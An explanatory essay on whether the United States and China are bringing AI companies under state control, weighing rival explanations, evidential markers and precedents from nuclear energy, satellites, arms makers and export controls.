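# Whether the United States and China are putting AI under state control, and how to tell

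## What is claimed about states and AI companies, and what are the rival explanations?

State control of artificial intelligence means that a government, rather than a company or its customers, decides which AI systems the company makes, who may have them, who owns them or who runs them. The question mostly concerns the United States and China because nearly all frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time) are headquartered there. Both governments have long bought from technology companies, funded research and regulated some of what the companies do. In 2026 the relationship became much more openly contentious. The Pentagon declared the American lab Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its model, and a few months later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. In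 *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), written for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Tsiporah Fried interprets the two episodes as signs that governments now treat such models as strategic assets. Others see familiar kinds of security rules, or companies adopting the language of defence ministries.

### The layers of the industry

An AI product rests on several industries stacked on one another, and a government can intervene in any of them.

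| Layer | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Huawei, Cambricon, SMIC |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance |
| Applications | ChatGPT (OpenAI), Copilot (Microsoft) | Doubao (ByteDance), Kling (Kuaishou) |

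Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can design or manufacture good ones, so a government that can withhold them can slow a rival's AI development. The United States does this through export controls, which require a government licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. China has responded by trying to make nearly every part of the supply chain at home, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes.

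The location of the data centres that supply AI's computing power determines which government can inspect them or order them to turn a customer away. In May 2025 the United States held about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the combined power of the linked processors that train and run AI) and China held 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Almost every start-up and research lab in the United States rents its computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, treats this dependence as a source of those companies' political influence. It also means that a government can reach hundreds of AI developers by dealing with only three companies.

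Security officials worry about the models themselves, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for an intruder. The two industries differ in how they release models, and this limits what either state can do. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and no government can recall copies people have already made. These models have many users abroad. Four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, were Chinese, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. That ranking covers only OpenRouter's customers, who care a good deal about price, so it is a poor guide to the whole market.

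Applications matter because of who comes to depend on them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the most important factor in the race between the two countries would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) discusses his remark alongside Washington's efforts to make other countries choose a side. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" export packages, covering everything from chips to software. Scholars at Fudan University, in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), see this as part of a dual-track policy that tightens control over who gets the best chips while actively promoting American products to everyone else. Chinese policy emphasizes cheap, efficient models and getting AI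 into factories, vehicles and robots, so adoption at home matters to Beijing at least as much as having the best model.

### Two claims in one

People who call AI companies "national assets" usually claim both that state decisions are replacing market decisions and that rivalry between the United States and China is the reason, though either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose a government lets a chipmaker sell its best processor abroad only if the company pays the treasury a fifth of the price of every sale. The finance minister wants the money to narrow a budget deficit and would drop the condition if tax receipts recovered. The fee is the same for allies and enemies, and nobody in the ministry asks what the buyer will do with the processor. The state has taken over a decision, because the company must bargain for permission to sell the processor abroad, whereas a sales tax would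 fall on all sellers and leave each of them free to choose its customers. In this case, the claim about state decisions holds but the claim about rivalry fails.

Rivalry between countries could also explain a company's decision without any state involvement. For example, a lab's founders might refuse customers from a rival country out of patriotism, without any official asking them to.

One rival explanation is that governments get involved with AI companies to raise money. Ely Sandler's essay *State Capitalism in America*, from the autumn of 2025, lists ways the Trump administration had begun to collect payments from particular companies, including the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and traces the practice to pressure on the government's finances. When the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China for a 25 percent fee, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him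 of "selling out" national security, as Fortune (2026) reported. That deal would be hard to explain if rivalry with China alone drove American policy.

Talk of a race is weak evidence of motive, because nearly everyone talks that way. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that people in Washington, Beijing and boardrooms see a zero-sum contest, but that none of these groups has a clear idea of what winning would mean. An official who wants revenue, jobs or a favour for a donor can describe any of these as a way to beat China.

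### From AI nationalism to soft nationalisation

The idea that states would take control of AI predates today's chatbots. In June 2018 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired the UK government's AI Safety Institute, gave it a name in his essay *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that progress in machine learning would unsettle economies and armies so badly that governments would have to act, and would do so in their own interest. He expected an accelerating arms race, more protection for national champions (companies that a government singles out to represent the country in world markets), and efforts to block foreign takeovers and attract talent. He added that he was predicting this, not endorsing it, and hoped AI would instead be a global public good, run by something between Wikipedia and the United Nations.

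In the essay, Hogarth listed nine things a state can do, roughly from most to least common: fund research, set helpful standards, subsidise venture capital, invest directly in companies, make large government purchases, ban foreign takeovers, ban foreign investment, ban partnerships with foreign companies, and nationalise companies. He expected governments to take the later steps much more often within a few years. In China, he noted close ties between companies and national policy, and talk of the state taking "special management shares" of 1 percent in technology companies. These are a form of golden share, a small holding with special rights such as a veto or a board seat.

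Hogarth predicted that Washington would bring no antitrust case against Google or Amazon, because it would care more about competing with China. But the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, so the rivalry evidently did not override ordinary competition law even as it intensified. As evidence for his forecast, Hogarth had quoted Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate hearing, in which Zuckerberg planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. Hogarth took the notes as a sign of where governments were heading, but they are at least as good a sign of what a company will tell a government when it wants to avoid regulation.

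By 2024 the debate had moved to what a takeover would look like. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would gather the frontier labs into a single project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. In *Soft Nationalization*, written with Corin Katzke for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) argued that this was wrong because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over a trillion dollars and had built AI into their other products, American officials believed in private competition, and there was no plausible legal way to nationalise a company the size of Nvidia. Cheng instead expected soft nationalisation, in which the state gains more authority over companies that stay privately owned. He thought the government would use one policy lever after another as its security concerns grew, and he sorted these levers into thirteen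 groups, from oversight and customer checks to shareholdings.

A reader of the post objected that these legal and share-price obstacles would hold only while officials regard AI as a normal technology, and that a government alarmed about superintelligence would overcome them. Cheng replied that owning a lab is different from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants control only over certain uses, such as cyber operations, weapons and denying the technology to China. If he is right, a state could tightly control who gets access to a model's hacking abilities but have almost no control over its price or its use in office software. Who is right depends on how alarmed officials become and how quickly, and neither side could establish that in 2024.

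### Three readings of the same measures

The state-control reading is that governments have taken over decisions companies used to make, and that superpower rivalry is the reason. Fried makes the fullest recent case for it. She argues that Washington has extended its strategy of denying technology to China from chips to the models themselves, and that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was fundamentally about whether a supplier's own rules may limit what a military does. Her evidence is uneven. She writes that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires companies to give the government early access to new models, but the order sets up a voluntary arrangement. The order cutting off foreign nationals is stronger evidence, since Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to switch the models off for everyone. Fried herself warns against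 pushing the comparison with China too far, and she says that Washington's stated reason is non-proliferation, which is also the classic reason for a security rule.

The rival reading is that this is ordinary security regulation, meaning published rules that forbid defined dangers, apply to a whole class of companies, can be challenged, and leave other decisions to the companies. Western governments restricted sales of computers to the Soviet bloc for decades without running the computer industry. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, shows that an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act, already authorises controls on dual-use technology (civilian goods with military uses), including commercial AI. The US government describes its own policy as ordinary regulation. Its June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models,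 as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Critics reply that officials broke this promise within days. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive to Anthropic was the preclearance the order had ruled out, with less process. A third possibility is that existing law fits AI badly. American export law developed around single transfers between known parties, as Just Security points out, but an AI model continually produces new output for strangers. Officials who stretch such a law to cover AI may appear to want more control than they do.

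The last explanation, company influence, reverses the direction of control. On this reading, companies use the language of rivalry to get the policy they want. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes in *AI Arms Race 2.0* a shift from deregulation to industrial policy that props up the industry, and dates its core measures to the Biden administration. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses came from the industry, and she found that the hearings portrayed other approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Hearings show whom the senators listened to, but not who made the decisions. The outcome of a particular decision is better evidence. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the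 president in person until he dropped a ban on chip sales to China. Companies can also use the same rhetoric to keep the state out. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, opposes government stakes in AI labs, arguing that America cannot beat China by copying it.

One reading need not fit everything a country does. China requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. Apart from the assessment's political content, this is a published rule for a class of companies, which fits the ordinary-regulation reading. But when the United States agreed to let China buy some H200 chips, Chinese officials discouraged Chinese labs from buying them, even though the H200 outperforms the domestic chips on offer. The officials wanted the demand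 to go to Chinese manufacturers, so the state, rather than the customer, was choosing the product. The two countries therefore have to be compared measure by measure, using markers (observable features that are more likely under one reading than another) that apply equally to both governments.

### Seeing, permitting, directing, owning

State involvement also comes in degrees, and much of the disagreement over words like "nationalisation" is about which degree the speaker means. Most state involvement falls into one of four degrees.

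Seeing means that the government requires companies to give it information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters, but the companies still decided what to build and sell. With permitting, the company proposes something and the state approves it, refuses it or approves it with conditions, as with an export licence or the Chinese security assessment. Directing means that officials make the choices themselves, such as which customers come first, what a data centre must run or which chip a lab should buy. Owning means that the state holds shares in the company or owns it outright.

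The steps follow, with some simplification, Paul Triolo's account in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, summer 2026). Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expects the United States to pass through visibility, then conditional permission, then operational integration, and to consider seizure only if those fail or a crisis comes. The visibility stage includes reporting, model evaluations and security requirements. Conditional permission would give officials a say over the release of a model's weights and over risky cyber or biological capabilities. Operational integration covers classified development, priority access to hardware and power, and the labs' dependence on defence contracts.

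A ministry that buys a lot from a company will often get its way, as any big customer does, but the company can still refuse if it accepts losing the contract. The ministry has something like command over the company only when refusal brings a penalty beyond the lost business.

Ownership doesn't fit neatly at the top of the ladder, because a small shareholding can give a government less power than licensing does. The Trump administration converted subsidies into a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, but an official who can forbid a sale to China has more control over that sale than a minority shareholder does. Sandler worries about the government using its regulatory powers to steer the companies whose shares it holds. People also want public ownership for reasons unrelated to China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security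 technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for taking over the labs in the public interest.

Triolo argues that soft nationalisation is under way in the United States, while China practises what he calls state steering. Chinese officials can already shape companies through registration, procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power, so they have little reason to seize a lab and some reason not to, since its best researchers might leave. He therefore places China further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts do, but closer to working control than the United States is. His judgement concerns the powers each government has, rather than how often officials use them or against whose wishes, and a government may leave most of its powers unused.

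## What evidence would tell state control from ordinary regulation?

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Much of the evidence people cite about governments and AI companies is about equally likely under all three readings. For example, officials and executives give speeches about winning the AI race whatever they intend to do.

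Citing "national security" is also weak evidence of state control. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, compared the motives that China, the European Union and the United States gave for their industrial measures between 2009 and 2024. After 2020 all three cited security more often. The change was sharpest in the United States, where more than a third of the measures with a stated motive cited security or geopolitics in 2020–2022, and the share rose again in the next two years. The European Union moved more slowly in the same direction. Since such different governments increasingly give the same justification, it does not show how much each of them decides.

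Large budgets are no better as evidence of state control. In the same data, financial support made up roughly 85 to 97 percent of industrial measures in both China and the European Union in every period, although the two treat their companies very differently. Heavy spending can even be evidence against control, since a government that could order a company to build a chip factory would have less need to pay for one.

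Export controls alone do little to distinguish state control from ordinary regulation, because governments use the same tool for many purposes. *Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from import tariffs. Brazil raised them on computing goods to strengthen its own industry, Pakistan added a duty on most imports to raise revenue, and Turkey suspended some duties to house people after earthquakes. A statistical model that the economists trained to recognise industrial policy from the type of measure alone did poorly, while one that used the written description did better. The United States could likewise use export licences for AI chips to keep the chips from a foreign army, to raise money, or to keep foreign customers dependent on American suppliers.

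### When officials call something a security matter

Such language matters in the political science theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In ordinary politics, people debate an issue, budget for it and vote on it. Securitisation begins when someone with standing, usually a leader or a ministry but sometimes a lobby, declares that the issue threatens the survival of something the audience values, such as the state or the national economy. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that people would otherwise have resisted, such as acting in secret or skipping the usual procedure. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

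Buzan and his co-authors call the declaration by itself a "securitising move". Securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim and, because of it, tolerates a break from the normal rules. On this theory, a speech about AI and national survival doesn't prove securitisation. It would be much closer to proof if a legislature accepted an order issued without the usual notice and hearing because it agreed that the danger could not wait.

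Securitisation theory is hard to apply to threats so well established that they no longer need justifying. The Dutch, for example, give their dikes priority without anyone having to argue that floods are dangerous. American export controls may be similar. They are a standing exception with its own office and forms, so it is hard to say whether an official who uses them is acting outside normal politics or within it. The theory also works best where an audience can reject the claim of a threat. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) applies the term to China's leaders, who in its account came to treat economic policy as a matter of the regime's survival and put political control over companies ahead of rapid growth. It cites laws such as the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support intelligence work. It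 is difficult to observe whether a Chinese audience accepted this or merely had no way to object.

Even a clear case of securitisation does not establish state control, because it does not show who makes the decisions afterwards. A government could suspend its normal procedures to give companies what they had asked for.

### How much one observation should count

Suppose that someone gives even odds to two readings, state control and ordinary security regulation, and leaves company influence aside for simplicity. The government then blocks a foreign takeover of an AI company. A government in control would very probably do this, say with probability 0.9. But an ordinary regulator might well do it too, since the United States, Europe and others have created or revived offices that review foreign investment, as Pearson and colleagues describe. Say that the probability there is 0.6. These numbers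 are invented, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what follows from them:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

So a headline about a blocked takeover should move this person only from 50 to 60 percent.

Now suppose that officials instead tell the company's board whom to appoint as chief executive. Governments seldom do this even when they are in control, so the probability might be 0.3. But ordinary regulators almost never do it, so the other probability might be 0.02:

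(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.15 / 0.16 ≈ 94%

The boardroom appointment is the rarer event but far better evidence, because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is 1.5 to 1 for the takeover decision and 15 to 1 for the appointment. Someone who initially thought state control was 20 percent likely would raise that to about 27 percent after the takeover decision, or about 79 percent after the appointment.

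Events that don't happen are also evidence, but their order of strength is reversed. If a year passes without officials choosing a chief executive, a 50 percent belief in state control should fall only to about 42 percent, because such orders are rare either way. If a foreign buyer tries to acquire a leading lab and the government allows the sale, the same belief should fall to 20 percent.

The 0.9 and the 0.02 are inputs to the arithmetic, and people who disagree about AI policy will disagree about them too. But they can at least argue about something definite, such as how often governments choose the managers of banks, telephone companies or arms makers that everyone agrees are only regulated.

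### Eight markers

Each of the markers below is a question, to which the three readings suggest different answers.

| Marker | State control | Ordinary security regulation | Company influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measure address a class or one company? | Often one company, on terms its rivals do not get | A class, defined by what its members make or sell | A class drawn to suit the largest companies, or a favour for one |
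| Do officials publish criteria and reasons? | They keep them private or change them from case to case | Yes, in enough detail to predict most decisions | Yes, in wording close to what the companies proposed |
| Can courts or legislatures overturn it, and do they? | Challenges are impossible, rare or without effect | Some challenges succeed, and officials comply | Companies seldom sue, because lobbying works |
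| Does it forbid a harm or direct the business? | It directs what to make, whom to serve or who is in charge | It forbids a defined harm and leaves the rest alone | It forbids mainly what weaker rivals do |
| Does the state take shares, revenue or appointments? | Yes, with votes, vetoes or a say over managers | No, apart from taxes and ordinary fees | Public money goes in, and few powers come with it |
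| Can the company, its staff and its capital leave or refuse? | Leaving needs permission, and refusal brings punishment | Yes, within limits known in advance | Yes, and the threat to leave wins concessions |
| Who prevails when the state's aim and the company's profit conflict? | The state, even at great cost to the company | The state on the defined harm, the company elsewhere | Usually the company |
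| Does it end when the stated danger ends? | It continues, often for a new reason | It lapses or narrows after review | It ends when the companies stop gaining from it |

Even the most general rule has to be applied to particular companies, so a letter addressed to one company is not in itself evidence of state control. The test is whether a rival in the same position got the same terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can also act without a general rule by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item. The distinction between a general rule and an order to one company is less clear in concentrated industries. A rule for all makers of the most advanced AI chips, for example, in practice applies mostly to Nvidia.

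Publishing a rule is evidence of ordinary regulation only if a company could use the text to predict what officials will do. A ban on anything "contrary to the national interest" is too vague for that. Some secrecy is normal in security work, since a licensing officer may know something about a buyer from intelligence sources. So a government that keeps its reasons from the public can still look like a regulator, but less so if it won't share them even confidentially with a judge.

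The record of what happened to those who sued the government is stronger evidence than the legal right to sue. A government that never loses may be taking only lawful measures, or judges may be deferring to it whenever it cites security. A government that sometimes loses and obeys the ruling is hard to reconcile with state control. An absence of lawsuits is harder to interpret, because a company with a good case may decide not to sue a ministry whose approval it needs for its next product.

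A useful test is how many choices a government order leaves a company, since any prohibition directs a business a little. For example, a chipmaker barred from selling its best chip to China will probably design a worse one for that market. A ban on selling to one buyer still leaves every other customer, while an order to serve one buyer first decides what the factory makes next. Chinese officials' advice against buying Nvidia's H200 falls in between, because it leaves a lab few options other than domestic chips.

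A government's shares in a company aren't always a sign of control. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, contrasts American proposals for a public stake in AI labs, which would let citizens share the profits, with China's national AI fund, which she thinks invests to fit companies' products to a domestic supply chain. She adds that a government with shares in a lab may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition, so a stake could leave the company freer than before. The rights that come with the shares matter more than their number. For example, Pearson and colleagues report that in 2016 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, took a 1 percent golden share in a Beijing internet company and named a director who could veto its content.

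One kind of evidence is whether founders can move abroad, researchers can join foreign labs, investors can sell, and companies can turn down contracts. Every state limits some of these choices. An engineer with a secrecy clearance cannot take the plans to a new employer, and a food company cannot refuse inspection. A penalty for refusing a contract points to control if it goes beyond losing the contract, and more strongly if it affects people's passports and savings. Zhang compares Chinese policy to a digital platform, on which the government attracts companies with subsidies and then strictly limits their ability to leave. A company that has never tried to leave provides little evidence either way.

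Cases in which the state's aim conflicts with a company's profit are probably the most informative and the hardest to find. When a government wants a lab to grow and the lab wants the same, the result fits all three readings, so one has to look for occasions when obedience cost the company money. In 2020, for example, the Chinese authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale days before its launch, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators. Even that case is mixed, because regulators also had ordinary worries about financial risk. The subject of the dispute matters too, since a company that loses an argument over exports may win one over taxes in the same month.

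The persistence of a restriction is weak evidence of state control by itself. Martín Espejo finds that many measures governments adopted in the crises after 2019 stayed in place, that export restrictions have become especially durable, and that measures justified by security tend to be less time-limited than others. Some of this is bureaucratic inertia, which should occur whatever the government's motive. Rivalry between great powers also has no end date, so the stated danger may continue. Restrictions aimed at narrower dangers provide a better test. If a restricted chip becomes obsolete or engineers fix the software flaw that prompted a restriction, and officials keep the restriction for a new reason, that favours state control. Persistence also bears more directly on motive than the other markers do. If Washington and Beijing settled their differences and a fee on chip exports remained,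 rivalry would seem a poor explanation for the fee.

### Counting cases fairly

Someone could apply all eight markers correctly and still get the wrong answer by choosing the cases badly. Suppose officials make 200 decisions about AI companies in a year. Under state control, perhaps 30 percent of them, or 60, would be orders about what to make or whom to serve. Under ordinary regulation, perhaps 2 percent would be, or four. An article built on the four most dramatic decisions could therefore be written in either case. The remedy is to define the group before looking at it, for instance as every licence application in a given quarter, and then count how many have the marker.

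Counting one decision several times causes a similar error. A single order produces a speech, a letter, a lawsuit and hundreds of news stories. If the person in the earlier example treated three reports of the same blocked takeover as three separate events, they would apply the ratio of 1.5 three times, and their belief in control would reach 77 percent instead of 60. Overlapping markers can cause the same mistake. An order to a single company is less likely to appear in a public register, and an unpublished order is harder to challenge in court. Someone who scores such an order under three markers and multiplies the results counts one fact three times. It is safer to estimate how often an order with all three features would occur under each reading.

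The largest gap in the evidence is usually the routine decisions that labs make without any official taking part, such as setting prices, hiring and dismissing people, changing products, and choosing which customers to pursue. A study that collects only government measures will find the government involved in every case, because it selected only cases with government involvement.

Even when no official is involved, a company may not be choosing freely. Pearson and colleagues describe businesses with large interests in China that changed what they said and did, under direct pressure or by censoring themselves. The Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific suspended staff who had supported the 2019 protests. Any company that depends on government licences, in any country, has similar reasons to guess what officials want and do it unasked. The cases that distinguish free choice from this kind of compliance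 are the ones where a company did something officials would clearly dislike and then kept its licences, contracts and chief executive.

### What the existing measurements capture

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure state involvement in business for decades, though not with AI labs in mind. The broadest effort is the *Product Market Regulation Indicators* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Every five years since 1998, the OECD has asked national authorities to fill in a long questionnaire, checked their answers, and scored each country from 0 (friendliest to competition) to 6. Half of the score covers state involvement, including public ownership, price controls, other obligations on private companies, and procurement rules.

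To measure public ownership, the OECD uses a questionnaire to ask whether the government controls at least one company in each of 24 sectors, directly or through special voting rights. It turns the answers into a score for scope, multiplies that by a score for how the state-owned companies are governed, and divides by six. A country with 4 for scope and 3 for governance would get 4 × 3/6 = 2. Because one company is enough for a yes, a state that controls one minor firm in a sector can get the same answer as a state that controls the whole sector.

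The scores mostly measure laws as written. As the OECD acknowledges, a country with competition-friendly laws that it doesn't enforce still gets a favourable score. Where American states make the rules, the scores use New York's to represent the whole country, except on questions of ownership. The latest round describes most countries as of 2023, before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. The scores would also miss informal pressure, such as a telephone call from an official to a chip buyer.

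Juhász and colleagues classified 47,283 national measures from 2010 to 2022, taken from Global Trade Alert, an independent database of government measures that affect foreign companies. Research assistants read 2,932 of the descriptions and judged whether each stated an aim of changing what the economy produces. A language model trained on those judgements classified the rest. Industrial policies identified this way made up between 44 and 63 percent of the measures with an identifiable goal.

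The economists take stated goals at face value and do not test whether a policy had a hidden aim or bound anyone. They defend this partly by arguing that governments usually want companies to take part and so have reason to state their aims. That argument is convincing for a subsidy, which fails if nobody applies, but less so for an order that a company would have resisted. The database also covers open governments better than closed ones, and it leaves out provincial and local measures because the coverage was too thin. Both gaps weaken any comparison of Washington with Beijing.

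Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) used the same database for the International Monetary Fund in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*. They counted a measure if its description suggested one of four motives, including national security, or if it affected a listed group of strategic products. They found 34,248 measures in 75 jurisdictions from 2009 to 2023, about 53 percent of them from China, the European Union and the United States. By contrast, in an earlier version of the data from Juhász and colleagues, China was not among the ten heaviest users of industrial policy. Evenett and colleagues attribute much of the difference in China's ranking to subsidies that companies disclose in their own reports, which account for most of the recorded Chinese subsidies and which Juhász and colleagues excluded.

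Neither team's count measures control. A small grant and a total ban each count as one measure, and the IMF data leave out product regulation and technical standards, which would cover many AI safety rules. Some of the underlying records are still useful for the markers. Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026) separates general strategies from regulations and from measures aimed at particular companies, and tracks whether measures remain in force, though full access requires a subscription. Even a detailed count of government measures will omit the requests that companies refused and the plans they dropped.

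Milhaupt and Zheng argue in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to state control of Chinese companies. The state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Large, successful companies of both kinds dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy. Milhaupt and Zheng think state capture, in which companies turn public power to their own ends, explains these similarities better than ownership does. On their account, a company that carries out state policy might be influencing the officials who wrote it.

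Pearson and colleagues also find that ownership reveals little, but they emphasise the party's power over companies. State investment firms typically buy less than 3 percent of a private company, and after the stock market crash of 2015 state funds came to hold shares in half of all listed companies. By 2018, 73 percent of companies outside the state sector had a Communist Party cell, a committee of party members among the staff. Because cells are so common, and the party had long required them without enforcing the rule strictly, having one is weak evidence that the party steers a company. A researcher would need to know what a particular cell did when the managers disagreed with it. Pearson and colleagues limit their claim mainly to large companies in strategic industries, and say that smaller ones are less affected.

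The two accounts describe different periods, so both could be right. Milhaupt and Zheng published in 2015, before the *People's Daily* bought its 1 percent stake and before the Ant Group affair. A company that controlled officials in 2014 might have had reason to fear them by 2020.

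## How have governments treated earlier strategic technologies?

Whether a government's treatment of AI companies is unusual depends on how governments treated earlier dual-use technologies. The best-documented cases are American, and in them the US government's approach ranged from owning the essential material to giving up its restrictions. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, nevertheless finds that governments take authority over the security uses of every dual-use technology that substantially changes the power of states. He cites nuclear energy, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and expects the same to happen with AI.

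### Nuclear energy

Congress imposed the strictest American controls on a strategic technology in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a year after Hiroshima. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and compensated existing owners. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that produced the material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private companies could run the government's plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. The president set the amount to produce each year. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore they mined.

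Congress controlled knowledge in much the same way. All data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power counted as "restricted data" unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because no official had to classify it. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see it, and anyone who disclosed it intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, the Commission could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other country, even Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

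This was full state control, since the government decided what to make, who could have it and who owned it. It was also set out in a published law that applied to everyone, had been debated by a legislature and compensated people who lost property. Published general rules are therefore a weak sign of ordinary regulation when they leave companies nothing to decide.

In 1954 the U.S. Congress let private companies build and own nuclear plants under licence. The government still owned the fuel. Power companies in effect borrowed it for a charge, and the Atomic Energy Commission could take it back. But the Commission now had to set minimum criteria for fuel licences by rule and, as far as practicable, charge commercial licensees the same rates. The government paid a "fair price" for new material that a company lawfully produced. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel as well.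 According to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces, Congress removed its earlier finding that government title was essential to national security, but added that private ownership did not affect the government's powers of control.

Congress loosened its control of nuclear technology while the rivalry with the Soviet Union was getting worse. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953. The rivalry was one reason for the change, since American officials wanted the country's reactors to lead the world's civilian market. Companies also influenced the terms, because they were reluctant to build reactors while an accident could bankrupt them, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability. Competition with another great power can thus lead a government either to take an industry away from companies or to hand it over to them.

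### Communications satellites and arms makers

In July 1962 the telephone company AT&T put an experimental communications satellite, Telstar, into orbit. Seven weeks later the U.S. Congress chose a new private company to own the commercial satellite system instead. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a worldwide network with foreign partners.

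The law's section *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* made Comsat a for-profit company and expressly not a government agency. The president chose its founders and approved its articles of incorporation. He then named three of its 15 directors, while the telephone and telegraph carriers elected six and the other shareholders six. The carriers together could own at most half of the voting shares, and nobody else could own more than 10 percent. Congress also reserved the right to change or repeal the law.

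Comsat became the only American owner in Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, and the only U.S. distributor of Intelsat's capacity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), a report on a bill to end these arrangements, attributes them to individual companies' unwillingness to take the financial risk. That explanation is incomplete, because AT&T had launched a satellite and many in Congress feared that it would extend its telephone monopoly into space. By 1999 a commercial rival, PanAmSat, was operating 19 satellites, as many as Intelsat. The committee thought that the ownership rules kept Comsat from raising money as freely as its competitors. Congress repealed most of those rules in 2000, and Lockheed Martin bought Comsat that year.

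Comsat looks like a case of state control on several of the markers, because the government picked one company, set limits on its owners and had the president appoint three of its directors. But the other directors could outvote the president's appointees four to one, and the exclusive franchise was worth a lot of money to the shareholders. The government held no shares, and its most important decision was who would run the business.

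American arms makers also have private shareholders, but they depend heavily on one customer, the government. In 1993 Pentagon officials told defence executives over dinner that shrinking budgets would not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, the government objected, and the companies dropped the deal in 1998. The Defense Production Act also lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's.

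These companies can still turn down the Pentagon. Northrop Grumman declined to bid for the Air Force's tanker aircraft in 2010 and later won the contract for its new bomber. Boeing declined to bid for the replacement of U.S. land-based nuclear missiles in 2019 and won a contract for a new fighter in 2025. Neither company appears to have lost much beyond the contract it declined to bid for. Grogan argues that the government is more than a buyer in this market because it decides, through security clearances, who may take part. That is true of classified work, but AI labs earn most of their money from customers who need no clearance.

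### Export controls and takeover review

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. No treaty bound the members, but they agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. Any member could block an exception. Companies were otherwise free to choose their products and customers, but breaking the rules could be expensive. After a subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, the US Congress barred the subsidiary's products from the country for three years.

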